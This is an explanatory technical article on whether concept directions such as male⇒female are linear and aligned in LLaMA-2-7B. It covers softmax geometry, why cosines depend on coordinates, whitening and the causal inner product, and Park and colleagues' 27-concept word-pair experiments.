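# Testing whether concept directions are linear and aligned in LLaMA-2 and similar language models

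## The two vector spaces of a language model and what is being tested

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. It represents both the text and the candidate words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept people would recognise, such as male versus female, corresponds to a direction among those vectors. For example, going from "king" to "queen" would move the vector the same way as going from "man" to "woman". From late 2023 onwards, researchers tested this idea on LLaMA-2, which Meta had released that July. Testing it is complicated because the model has one set of vectors for texts and another for words. A concept could have a direction in either set, both or neither, and if it has one in each, the two may differ.

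### From two vectors to a probability

Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the last step of the computation as follows. The network turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$, the context embedding. For every token $y$ the model also stores a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, the unembedding vector. The probability of $y$ coming next is

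$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

This formula is the softmax. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one.

A toy model with three words and two coordinates shows how this works. Let $\gamma$("king") = (1, 0), $\gamma$("queen") = (1, 1) and $\gamma$("table") = (0, 0), and suppose the context "Long live the" has the embedding (2, −1). The dot products are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "king" gets 67%, "queen" 24% and "table" 9%. Now suppose an earlier sentence makes clear that the monarch is a woman, and this moves the context embedding to (2, 1). "Queen" rises to 71% and "king" falls to 26%. The step from "king" to "queen"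 is (0, 1) and the step from the old context to the new one is (0, 2), so the two steps point the same way, by construction.

In most writing on machine learning, "embedding" means the table at the bottom of the network, where the model looks up a vector for each token it reads. In the papers discussed here, it means $\lambda(x)$, the vector at the top, which depends on the whole text so far. LLaMA-2 has both, and its input table is separate from its table of unembedding vectors. The many layers in between also have their own vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the softmax formula describes only the final layer, so theorems that start from it do not carry over to the intermediate layers.

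### Concepts as directions

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that one can change without changing anything else, such as language (French instead of English) or gender (female instead of male). They consider only concepts with two values. A counterfactual pair is two words or two contexts that differ only in that factor, such as "king" and "queen", or a sentence about a king and the same sentence about a queen. Subtracting one vector of the pair from the other gives a difference vector. If a concept's difference vectors share a direction, that is the concept direction. In practice their directions vary, and researchers usually estimate the concept direction by averaging the difference vectors.

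The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) defines the claims under test precisely. A concept has a linear encoding in the unembedding space if the words in every counterfactual pair differ by a positive multiple of the same unit vector $u$. It has a linear encoding in the embedding space if the same holds for pairs of contexts with some unit vector $v$. When $u=v$, the paper calls the representation matched. A plainer name is raw alignment, since the comparison uses the vectors exactly as the model stores or computes them.

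Linear encoding is a stronger claim than it may look, because it has consequences for what the model predicts. From the softmax,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the "king"–"queen" difference is exactly parallel to the "man"–"woman" difference, these log-odds are proportional for the two pairs in every possible context. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) also prove the converse, ignoring any components of the vectors that never affect a prediction. This condition is very unlikely to hold exactly for real words. For example, a text about the most powerful piece on a chessboard favours "queen" over "king" but gives no reason to prefer "woman" to "man". The experiments can instead look for approximate linear encoding, where the differences are much closer to parallel than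 those of unrelated words.

### Why good predictions do not fix the angles

There is a more basic difficulty with measuring angles at all. Take any invertible matrix $A$, which is to say any reversible stretching, shearing or rotation of the space. Replace every unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$ and every context embedding $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Then

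$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)=\lambda^{\top}A^{-1}A\gamma=\lambda\cdot\gamma$$

Every dot product is the same as before, so every probability is too. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and the old and new vectors do this equally well. Adding one constant vector to all the unembedding vectors also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it, which is one reason to work with differences between word vectors. Marconato and colleagues show that if two models of equal dimension make identical predictions, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space, then some such $A$ relates their vectors.

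Parallel vectors stay parallel under any $A$, so exact linear encoding is a property of the model's predictions and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Angles can depend on that choice. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve all cosines. This also affects measurements of approximate linear encoding, because a change of coordinates can make two nearly parallel differences more or less parallel.

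In the toy model, let $A$ be a shear that adds $k$ times each word vector's second coordinate to its first coordinate. The last column of the table shows a measure explained below.

| $k$ | "Queen" minus "king" | Context difference | P("queen") after "Long live the" | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 24% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 24% | 0.71 | 0.87 |
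| 10 | (10, 1) | (0, 2) | 24% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The same predictions are compatible with both perfect raw alignment and almost none. The dot product between a context difference and a word difference does not depend on $A$. Changing $A$ can therefore change the size of a nonzero cosine between them, but a positive cosine stays positive and a zero cosine stays zero.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, showed this in two small trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible matrix into each and applying its inverse in the next layer. No predicted label changed, but the cosines between pairs of internal vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other.

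Angles in a real model may still be meaningful, because the argument covers only the prediction objective and training involves more than that. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report using weight decay, which steadily shrinks the model's stored numbers and so favours some coordinates over others. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simpler linear models and found that the cosines are not unique in some of them, while in others a similar penalty on the weights determines the cosines, though not in a way anyone intended. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), argues that the problem goes away if training forces the vectors onto a sphere. LLaMA-2 normalises its last-layer vector, up to a learned factor for each coordinate, but puts no such constraint on the unembedding vectors.

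### Raw alignment and whitened alignment

If the coordinates are arbitrary, one solution is to choose a standard set. Whitening does this by multiplying a collection of vectors by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Park and colleagues use the covariance of the unembedding vectors, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, to change coordinates. They derive this choice from the requirement that unrelated concepts be at right angles, which defines what they call the causal inner product. Word vectors become $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\gamma$, so context embeddings must become $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}\lambda$ to keep the predictions unchanged. Whitened alignment is the claim that a concept's two directions coincide in these new coordinates.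 In the original coordinates, this means that multiplying the word direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives a vector that points along the context direction.

The whitened cosine is 0.87 in every row of the table because any $A$ that changes the vectors also changes their covariance, and the two effects cancel. Unlike raw alignment, whitened alignment therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates in which training left the model, only on what the model predicts given its vocabulary. This stability doesn't make whitening the right choice, because whitening with the covariance of the context embeddings would give an equally stable but usually different number.

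Evidence for one of these two hypotheses is not automatically evidence for the other. Both can hold exactly for the same concept only if multiplying its word direction by the covariance matrix leaves that direction unchanged. This is guaranteed when the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, and is a coincidence otherwise. The reasons to expect each hypothesis also differ. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vector which measures a concept in a context is a different kind of object from the context vector itself, and that treating the two as members of one ordinary Euclidean space needs a justification. This is a reason not to assume raw alignment. Jiang and colleagues, however, argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, pushes the two raw directions together.

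### LLaMA-2-7B

Most of the experiments use the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens. It has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the unembedding table holds about 131 million numbers. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from it lists 32 layers and separate input and output tables.

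This model is old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and it was well behind the best even at its release. It scored 45.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Researchers used it more for access and timing than for its ability. These experiments need every number in the unembedding table and the last-layer vector for any text, and a company's chat interface provides neither. Meta released the weights for research and commercial use, and a 7-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Park, Choe and Veitch published the first version of their study about four months after the release. Jiang and colleagues then reused its word pairs on the same model, which made the results comparable. Lee and colleagues list twelve studies that found linear representations. Six of them used a LLaMA-2 model, but of those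 six, only the Park and Jiang studies looked at the final layer alone.

Newer models use the same softmax step, so the definitions and the invariance argument apply to them unchanged. Their internal design is also similar. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka remarks on how similar open models remain, and Raschka elsewhere lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with the same kinds of normalisation, position encoding and feed-forward layer as LLaMA-2. Google's Gemma, however, uses a single table for both input and output, so its unembedding vectors also serve as input embeddings, which Park and colleagues suspect affects their geometry. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested 17 later open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. These models have vectors with 896 to 5,120 coordinates and vocabularies of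 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

### How large a cosine is large?

Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never point in similar directions, though two random arrows on a sheet of paper easily can. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why for vectors with 384 coordinates. A random vector of length one spreads its squared length over all the coordinates, about 1/384 each, so it has only a small component in any one direction, including that of another random vector.

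*Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) gives a short proof that the cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions, multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, approaches a standard normal distribution as $d$ grows. In LLaMA-2-7B, where $d=4096$, chance cosines therefore average zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or about 0.016, and their average absolute value is about 0.012. For the models that Acharya and colleagues tested, this chance value falls from about 0.027 at 896 dimensions to 0.011 at 5,120.

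In LLaMA-2, two random directions have a cosine at least 0.05 away from zero only about once in 700 tries. A cosine of 0.1 is far above chance, at more than six standard deviations from zero, but it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the two directions are still far from aligned.

The chance level also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of real model vectors. Acharya and colleagues cite a series of studies in which a few dimensions account for most of the variation in a model's internal vectors. Two unrelated differences can both have large components along those dimensions, and so have a cosine well above 0.012 without sharing a concept. The 0.012 figure is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the chance level, and a comparison with differences between random pairs of real words or contexts from the same model is a stricter control.

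## Do word pairs share a direction? The 27-concept test on LLaMA-2

The idea that word pairs share a direction dates from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that, in the word vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". Such analogies became a standard test for word vectors. Each question has the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", and the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $b-a+c$, excluding the three words in the question.

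*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced word vectors that reportedly scored 75% on the usual analogy test. But that test covered only 15 relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the broader Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. They trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the older test but 28.5% on BATS.

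Accuracy varies widely around that average, depending on the relation. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* lists GloVe at 59.9% on inflections such as "student"/"students" and 31.5% on encyclopedic relations such as capitals. GloVe scores only about 10% on word formation ("life"/"lifeless") and on dictionary relations such as synonyms or the parts of a thing.

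But analogy scores measure shared directions only indirectly. A question can fail even when the pairs nearly share a direction, because some other word lies closer to the computed point. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, found that averaging over several word pairs improves accuracy. A question can also succeed for reasons other than a shared direction. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, suspect that some of the success on encyclopedic relations comes merely from words of one category, such as capitals, lying near each other.

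### The 27 concepts

Park and colleagues compared the difference vectors directly instead of using analogy questions. They used the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2-7B and chose 27 concepts, with 641 counterfactual pairs in all.

| Kind of concept | Concepts | Example | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 6 | "accept" ⇒ "accepts" | 27–47 |
| Word formation | 6 | "able" ⇒ "unable" | 5–18 |
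| Other grammar and spelling | 5 | "album" ⇒ "albums" | 4–63 |
| Meaning and word frequency | 6 | "actor" ⇒ "actress" | 11–32 |
| Translation | 4 | "April" ⇒ "avril" | 22–46 |

The smallest set is pronoun⇒possessive ("he"/"his"), with four pairs, and the largest is noun⇒plural, with 63. Male⇒female has 11. Most come from BATS, but GPT-4 generated the pairs for eight concepts, including all the translations.

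Seventeen of the 27 concepts concern grammar, word formation or capitalisation, so the test covers the form of words more than their meaning. The six verb concepts also overlap, because they are the six ways of pairing four forms ("add", "adds", "adding", "added"). For example, the step from "adding" to "added" is the step from "add" to "added" minus the step from "add" to "adding". Success on all six is therefore weaker evidence than success on six unrelated concepts would be.

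### Projecting each pair on a direction estimated without it

For a concept with $n$ pairs, Park and colleagues set one pair aside and average the difference vectors of the other $n-1$ to estimate the concept direction:

$$\bar\gamma_{(-i)}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\gamma(y_j(1))-\gamma(y_j(0))\big]$$

Here $y_j(0)$ and $y_j(1)$ are the two words of pair $j$, such as "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues project the held-out pair's difference on this direction, which measures how far the step from one word to the other goes along it. They repeat this for every pair. The projections use the causal inner product, so they take place in whitened coordinates. For comparison, they also project the differences between the two words in each of 100,000 random pairs on the concept direction.

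Leaving the pair out matters because including its difference in the mean pulls the mean towards that difference. Suppose four pairs share no direction, and their differences are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, where cosines between random vectors are around 0.01, that would look like strong evidence of a shared direction. If we leave out the first pair, the mean of the others is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its cosine with the first difference is zero, as it should be for unrelated pairs.

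With $n$ unrelated pairs of equal length, the spurious cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.30 for the 11 male⇒female pairs and still 0.13 for the 63 plural pairs. Without the leave-one-out step, all 27 concepts would have appeared to pass even if their word pairs shared no direction.

### Twenty-six concepts pass and thing⇒part fails

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs align clearly with the direction defined by the other pairs, much more than random pairs do. The exception is thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". The evidence is one histogram per concept, with no accompanying numerical score or significance test. In the paper's main text, thing⇒part is the only exception, but the appendix has the looser wording "some concepts, such as" thing⇒part.

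Thing⇒part probably failed because it is hardly a concept in Park and colleagues' own sense. "King" and "queen" differ in one factor, but a bus has wheels, doors and an engine as well as seats, and the step from "bus" to "seats" doesn't tell us what the step from another object to one of its parts should be. A shortage of pairs doesn't explain the failure, since thing⇒part has 13, more than several concepts that passed. The relation was hard for older word vectors too. In a series of models that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts, accuracy on part–whole questions was 3% or 4%.

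By the same reasoning thing⇒colour ("ant"/"black") ought to fail as well, and it passes. One possible reason is a leak in the leave-one-out step, which removes the pair but not the word. English has few common colour words, so the 21 pairs very probably use some of them more than once. Suppose two differences end in the same word and have nothing else in common, with all the word vectors equally long and at right angles. For words $a$, $b$ and a shared $c$,

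$$\cos(c-a,\;c-b)=\frac{c\cdot c}{\sqrt2\,|c|\cdot\sqrt2\,|c|}=\frac12$$

So if "black" also appears in another pair, the held-out pair will partly align with the estimated direction even if no general direction from things to their colours exists. This would not affect concepts such as noun⇒plural, where each word normally appears in only one pair.

### Average cosines within and between concepts

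Jiang and colleagues used the same word pairs and model but measured agreement differently. They computed the ordinary cosine between difference vectors and averaged it separately for vectors from the same concept and vectors from different concepts. They did not estimate a concept direction or apply whitening.

The resulting heatmap has a brighter diagonal. Differences within a concept have what the paper calls "nontrivial alignment", while differences from separate concepts are almost at right angles. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison, and its wording is much more modest than its results for a small simulated model, where the corresponding averages within a concept are at least 0.97 and the differences are almost exactly parallel. Still, the LLaMA-2 heatmap shows that the result of Park and colleagues is not an artifact of their choice of inner product.

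### Leaning towards a direction and being parallel to it

The histograms establish something much weaker than exactly parallel differences, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much weaker.

Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. If the random pairs are drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, their projections should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, and the difference between two random words should typically have a length of $\sqrt{2\times4096}$, or about 90. A counterfactual pair with a difference of that length and a projection of 10 would be about seven standard deviations from the mean of the random pairs, but its cosine with the concept direction would be only 0.11. A pair parallel to the direction would have a projection of 90. In the published histograms, the labelled marks on the projection axis stop at 10 or 20 for every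 concept except thing⇒colour, where they stop at 40.

The true cosines are probably somewhat higher than this suggests, because related words tend to lie closer together than random ones and so have shorter differences. Still, the difference between the words in a pair appears to be large and mostly specific to that pair, with only a small component shared across pairs.

The same arithmetic links the two studies. If the differences within a concept have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other and are otherwise unrelated, then a tenth of each one's squared length lies along the shared direction. Each difference therefore has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, with that direction. A leave-one-out estimate gives a lower cosine because the estimated direction is noisy. It would be about 0.30 with 63 pairs and 0.16 with four. When the pair being tested is left out, having few pairs therefore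 makes a concept harder to detect rather than easier. It also makes the result less reliable, since four histogram entries can fall on the right side by chance.

Whether this result supports the linear representation hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is used for. A small shared component can be enough to classify words, because random words vary little along any one direction. But it does not make the log-odds of a concept's pairs proportional, as exact linear encoding would, because most of each pair's difference lies in other directions, which can also affect the prediction.

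### A baseline of random words leaves one alternative open

Another gap comes from the arithmetic of averages. The mean of the differences equals the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first words. If we match Austria with Paris and France with Vienna, the mean difference over all countries and capitals stays exactly the same, and so does the average projection on it. Leaving out one pair at a time changes little when there are many pairs.

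The country⇒capital direction is thus a line from the average country to the average capital, so mismatched country-capital pairs would also tend to point along it. Comparing with random word pairs can show that capitals as a group lie in a different place from countries as a group, but not that the step from Austria leads to Vienna in particular.

For some concepts, how the words are paired hardly matters. If French words as a group lie to one side of English words, that is already a direction for language. For other concepts, such as capitals, the relation consists entirely of which words are paired.

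A stricter baseline re-pairs the words within a concept at random and checks whether the true pairs share a direction more closely than the false ones. Fournier and colleagues did this for older word vectors on BATS, using a score for which chance is 0.5. The real relations scored above chance, so the pairing mattered. Scores were highest for inflections and low for encyclopedic and dictionary relations. Applying the same test to LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors would show which of the 26 successes depend on how the words are paired and which reflect only a difference between the two groups of words.

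### Single tokens

The test can use only words that LLaMA-2 stores as one token, since only these have their own unembedding vector. The tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the test excludes the pair "prince"/"princess". BATS offers 50 pairs for each relation, but this requirement left Park and colleagues with only five for adjectives with "un-" and six for verbs with "-able". The remaining words tend to be common, and rare words may not behave the same way.

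A single token can also have several uses. "Est" is a French word, but LLaMA-2 also outputs it as a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", and it has the same vector in every case. Park and colleagues can discard words that the tokenizer splits, but they can't remove this ambiguity, which they say adds a lot of noise.

Some word pairs also fit their concepts imperfectly. "Bad"/"terrible" is meant to show the change from a frequent word to an infrequent one, but the two words also differ in strength. "According"/"accordingly" is treated as an adjective and its adverb. Such errors mostly make a shared direction harder to detect and would not normally create one, so the 26 positive results seem conservative and the single negative result is harder to interpret.

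### Other tests on LLaMA-2 and newer models

Two further studies ran analogy questions on LLaMA-2-7B, and their results are consistent with a weak shared component among word pairs. *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Santu, 2024) used BATS with about 80,000 candidate words. The model's word vectors gave the right answer 14.5% of the time from a single example pair and 20.0% when the differences of many pairs were averaged. With averaging, accuracy was 33% on inflections and 36% on word formation, but 9% on encyclopedic relations and 3% on dictionary ones. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 tokens, so most of these words cannot have their own unembedding vector, and the study does not directly test the same unembedding table.

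Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took vectors from the model's inner layers after feeding in each word with a fixed phrase before it, such as "She travelled to". They checked whether Athens minus Greece plus China had Beijing as its nearest neighbour among the words of that task. Accuracy was 47% with the raw vectors and 80% after they multiplied the vectors by a matrix. They built the matrix from 80 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and chose heads that copy the meanings of words. For spelling-related tasks such as "code"/"coding", heads that copy literal tokens worked better.

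Feucht and colleagues attribute this to interference, because a word's vector holds its meaning, spelling and grammar together, and the difference between two words' vectors mixes them. If unembedding vectors also mix these properties, that would explain why differences point partly along a concept direction without being parallel to it. This is a plausible extension of their explanation, but they did not test the unembedding table.

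There is less evidence on this question from newer models. Park and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma-2B, but for that model they published only comparisons between the directions of different concepts, which do not show how closely the word pairs within each concept align. Lee and colleagues warn that a linear representation in one model does not guarantee one in another with different training data or a different architecture. The word list would also change, because each tokenizer splits words differently. A model with a 256,000-token vocabulary can keep many more words whole than LLaMA-2 does, which should allow more pairs for the concepts that have only four or five here.

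## Are unrelated concepts orthogonal? The causal inner product on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

LLaMA-2's word vectors have at least an approximate direction for most of the 27 concepts, but this does not establish how the directions relate to one another. If the directions of unrelated concepts were orthogonal, meaning at right angles, moving a vector along one would not change its position along the others. The prediction objective does not determine the angles, so Park and colleagues required unrelated concepts to be orthogonal and looked for a way of measuring angles that would make them so.

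### Causal separability

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, so that every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be switched to both French and Russian at once.

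Separability depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur. If most French texts were about men, language and gender would be correlated in the training data but still causally separable.

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary one is the dot product. Any other has the form $u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if

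$$\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\bar\gamma_W^\top M\,\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

for every pair of causally separable concepts $W$ and $Z$, where $\bar\gamma_W$ is the concept direction of $W$ among the unembedding vectors.

A toy vocabulary of four words shows what $M$ does. Let "king" be at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The male⇒female step is (1, 0) in both languages and the English⇒French step is (1, 1) for both genders, so each concept has an exact direction. The ordinary cosine between them is 0.71. Now take

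$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (1, 1) by $M$ gives (0, 4), which has a dot product of zero with (1, 0), so the two concepts are orthogonal under this inner product.

### From the word direction to the context direction

The requirement of orthogonality has a useful consequence: it determines a concept's direction among the context embeddings from its direction among the words.

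Park and colleagues define the context direction using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context makes female words more likely but should not change the odds of any separable concept, such as whether the next word is French. If the difference between the two contexts' representations points in the same direction for every such pair, that direction is the context direction $\bar\lambda_W$.

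By the softmax formula, the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is the dot product of the context difference with $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$. The definition therefore amounts to two conditions:

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0\ \text{ for every separable } Z$$

The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ meets both conditions. Its dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ is $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\bar\gamma_W$, the squared length of $\bar\gamma_W$ under the causal inner product, which is positive. Its dot product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ is $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\bar\gamma_Z$, which is zero by the definition of a causal inner product.

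No other direction satisfies both conditions if the space has $d$ dimensions and there are $d-1$ concepts separable from $W$ whose directions, together with that of $W$, span it. Only one line is orthogonal to the directions of those $d-1$ concepts, and the first condition determines which way along that line $\bar\lambda_W$ points. So $\bar\lambda_W$ and $M\bar\gamma_W$ point the same way.

In the toy vocabulary, $M$ turns the male⇒female word direction $\bar\gamma_W = (1, 0)$ into the context direction (4, −4). Adding (4, −4) to a context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" over "king". The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, so they are not aligned in the raw coordinates. Multiplying word vectors by $M^{1/2}$ and context vectors by $M^{-1/2}$ preserves every prediction and turns both directions into $M^{1/2}\bar\gamma_W$.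 Park and colleagues call this the unification of the two representations.

The proof is short but relies on strong assumptions. For LLaMA-2-7B, it requires 4,095 other concepts, all separable from $W$ and all with exact directions, while the experiments cover 27 concepts with approximate directions. The theorem is a good reason to try $M\bar\gamma_W$ as the context direction, but whether it works in a real model has to be tested.

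### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

One could in principle find $M$ by collecting thousands of concept directions and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues considered this infeasible and used a statistical assumption instead. Let $\gamma$ be the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They assume that the token's scores on two separable concepts, $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$, are independent, although their proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. Intuitively, knowing that a random word is French barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the vocabulary list, and the concepts may well be correlated in running text.

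The derivation uses $d$ mutually separable concepts whose word directions span the space. These directions, each scaled to length one under the causal inner product, are the columns of a matrix $G$.

1. Since the columns are orthogonal and of length one under $M$, we have $G^\top MG=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rearranging gives $M^{-1}=GG^\top$ and $G^\top M=G^{-1}$.
2. By the argument above, the context directions are the columns of $MG$. The covariance matrix of a random token's scores on them is $G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,MG$. The scores are uncorrelated, so this matrix is diagonal. Call it $D^{-1}$.
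3. Substituting $G^\top M=G^{-1}$ gives $G^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,G^{-\top}=D^{-1}$, and therefore $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=GD^{-1}G^\top$.

If $D$ is the identity, the last equation becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=GG^\top=M^{-1}$. The causal inner product and the context direction are then

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$$

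The second equation is whitened alignment. Both can be computed from the unembedding table without any labelled concepts.

The matrix $M$ in the toy example is the inverse covariance of its four words. Gender and language are orthogonal under $M$ because they are uncorrelated, with each combination occurring once. If we delete "reine", the only French word left is male, and the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.5 instead of zero. Real vocabularies have many such gaps. LLaMA-2 has no single token for "princess", while the fragment "cess" counts as much as "king" in the covariance. The assumption can therefore be only approximately true for LLaMA-2.

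### What the assumptions leave open

Setting $D=I$ is a choice. A symmetric matrix for LLaMA-2-7B has 8,390,656 independent entries, and making 4,096 directions orthogonal imposes 8,386,560 constraints. The remaining 4,096 free numbers are the diagonal entries of $D$, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. With $D=I$, the vocabulary varies equally along every concept, measured in the inner product's own units.

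If the other assumptions hold, the inverse covariance makes separable concepts orthogonal whatever the true $D$ is, because rearranging step 3 gives $G^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}G=D$, and $D$ is always diagonal. Changing $D$ only lengthens or shortens these concepts' context directions.

The choice of $M$ does matter for concepts that are not separable. Suppose two separable concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third concept, related to both, has direction (1, 1). If $M$ is the identity, the cosine between the first and the third is 0.71. If $M$ stretches the second coordinate threefold, the first two concepts are still orthogonal, but that cosine falls to 0.32. The size of the causal cosine between related concepts is therefore partly a matter of convention.

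The single covariance matrix also gives every token the same weight, a choice the same group has since reconsidered. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* replaces it with a different matrix for each context, $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]$, which weights each token by its predicted probability. The two matrices are the same when all tokens are equally likely, but this rarely happens in a language model, and they can be very different when the probability is concentrated on very few tokens. If only "father" and "uncle" have any significant probability, the weighted covariance contains no variation in gender and can't be inverted in that direction without some correction. The fixed matrix is at best an average description that doesn't apply to any particular context.

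### The heatmap of 27 concepts

To test the estimate on LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues averaged the difference vectors for each of the 27 concepts, scaled the averages to length one, and plotted the absolute causal inner product for all 351 pairs of concepts. Most of these values, which are cosines in whitened coordinates, are close to zero. The method does not force these concepts to be orthogonal, since the covariance matrix comes from the whole vocabulary and not from the 641 word pairs.

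The larger values form two main blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four translation concepts. Capitalisation (lower⇒upper) also overlaps with every translation concept except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, because German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns, while French and Spanish have conventions similar to each other.

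Simple geometry explains much of the two blocks. Suppose the average English, French, German and Spanish words are all equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Then English⇒French and French⇒German, which meet at French, have an absolute cosine of 0.5, while English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, which are opposite edges, have a cosine of zero. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that English⇒French overlaps strongly with the two concepts that share French and hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. Seven of the ten verb concepts also share a starting point, the plain form of the verb. Many of their pairs probably start from the same word, such as "accept", which would make their directions overlap further.

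English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are nearly orthogonal, but they don't seem to meet the definition of causal separability, since a combination such as "both French and Spanish" makes no sense. This is consistent with the theory, which requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but allows other concepts to be orthogonal too. An inner product near zero is therefore not by itself evidence of separability.

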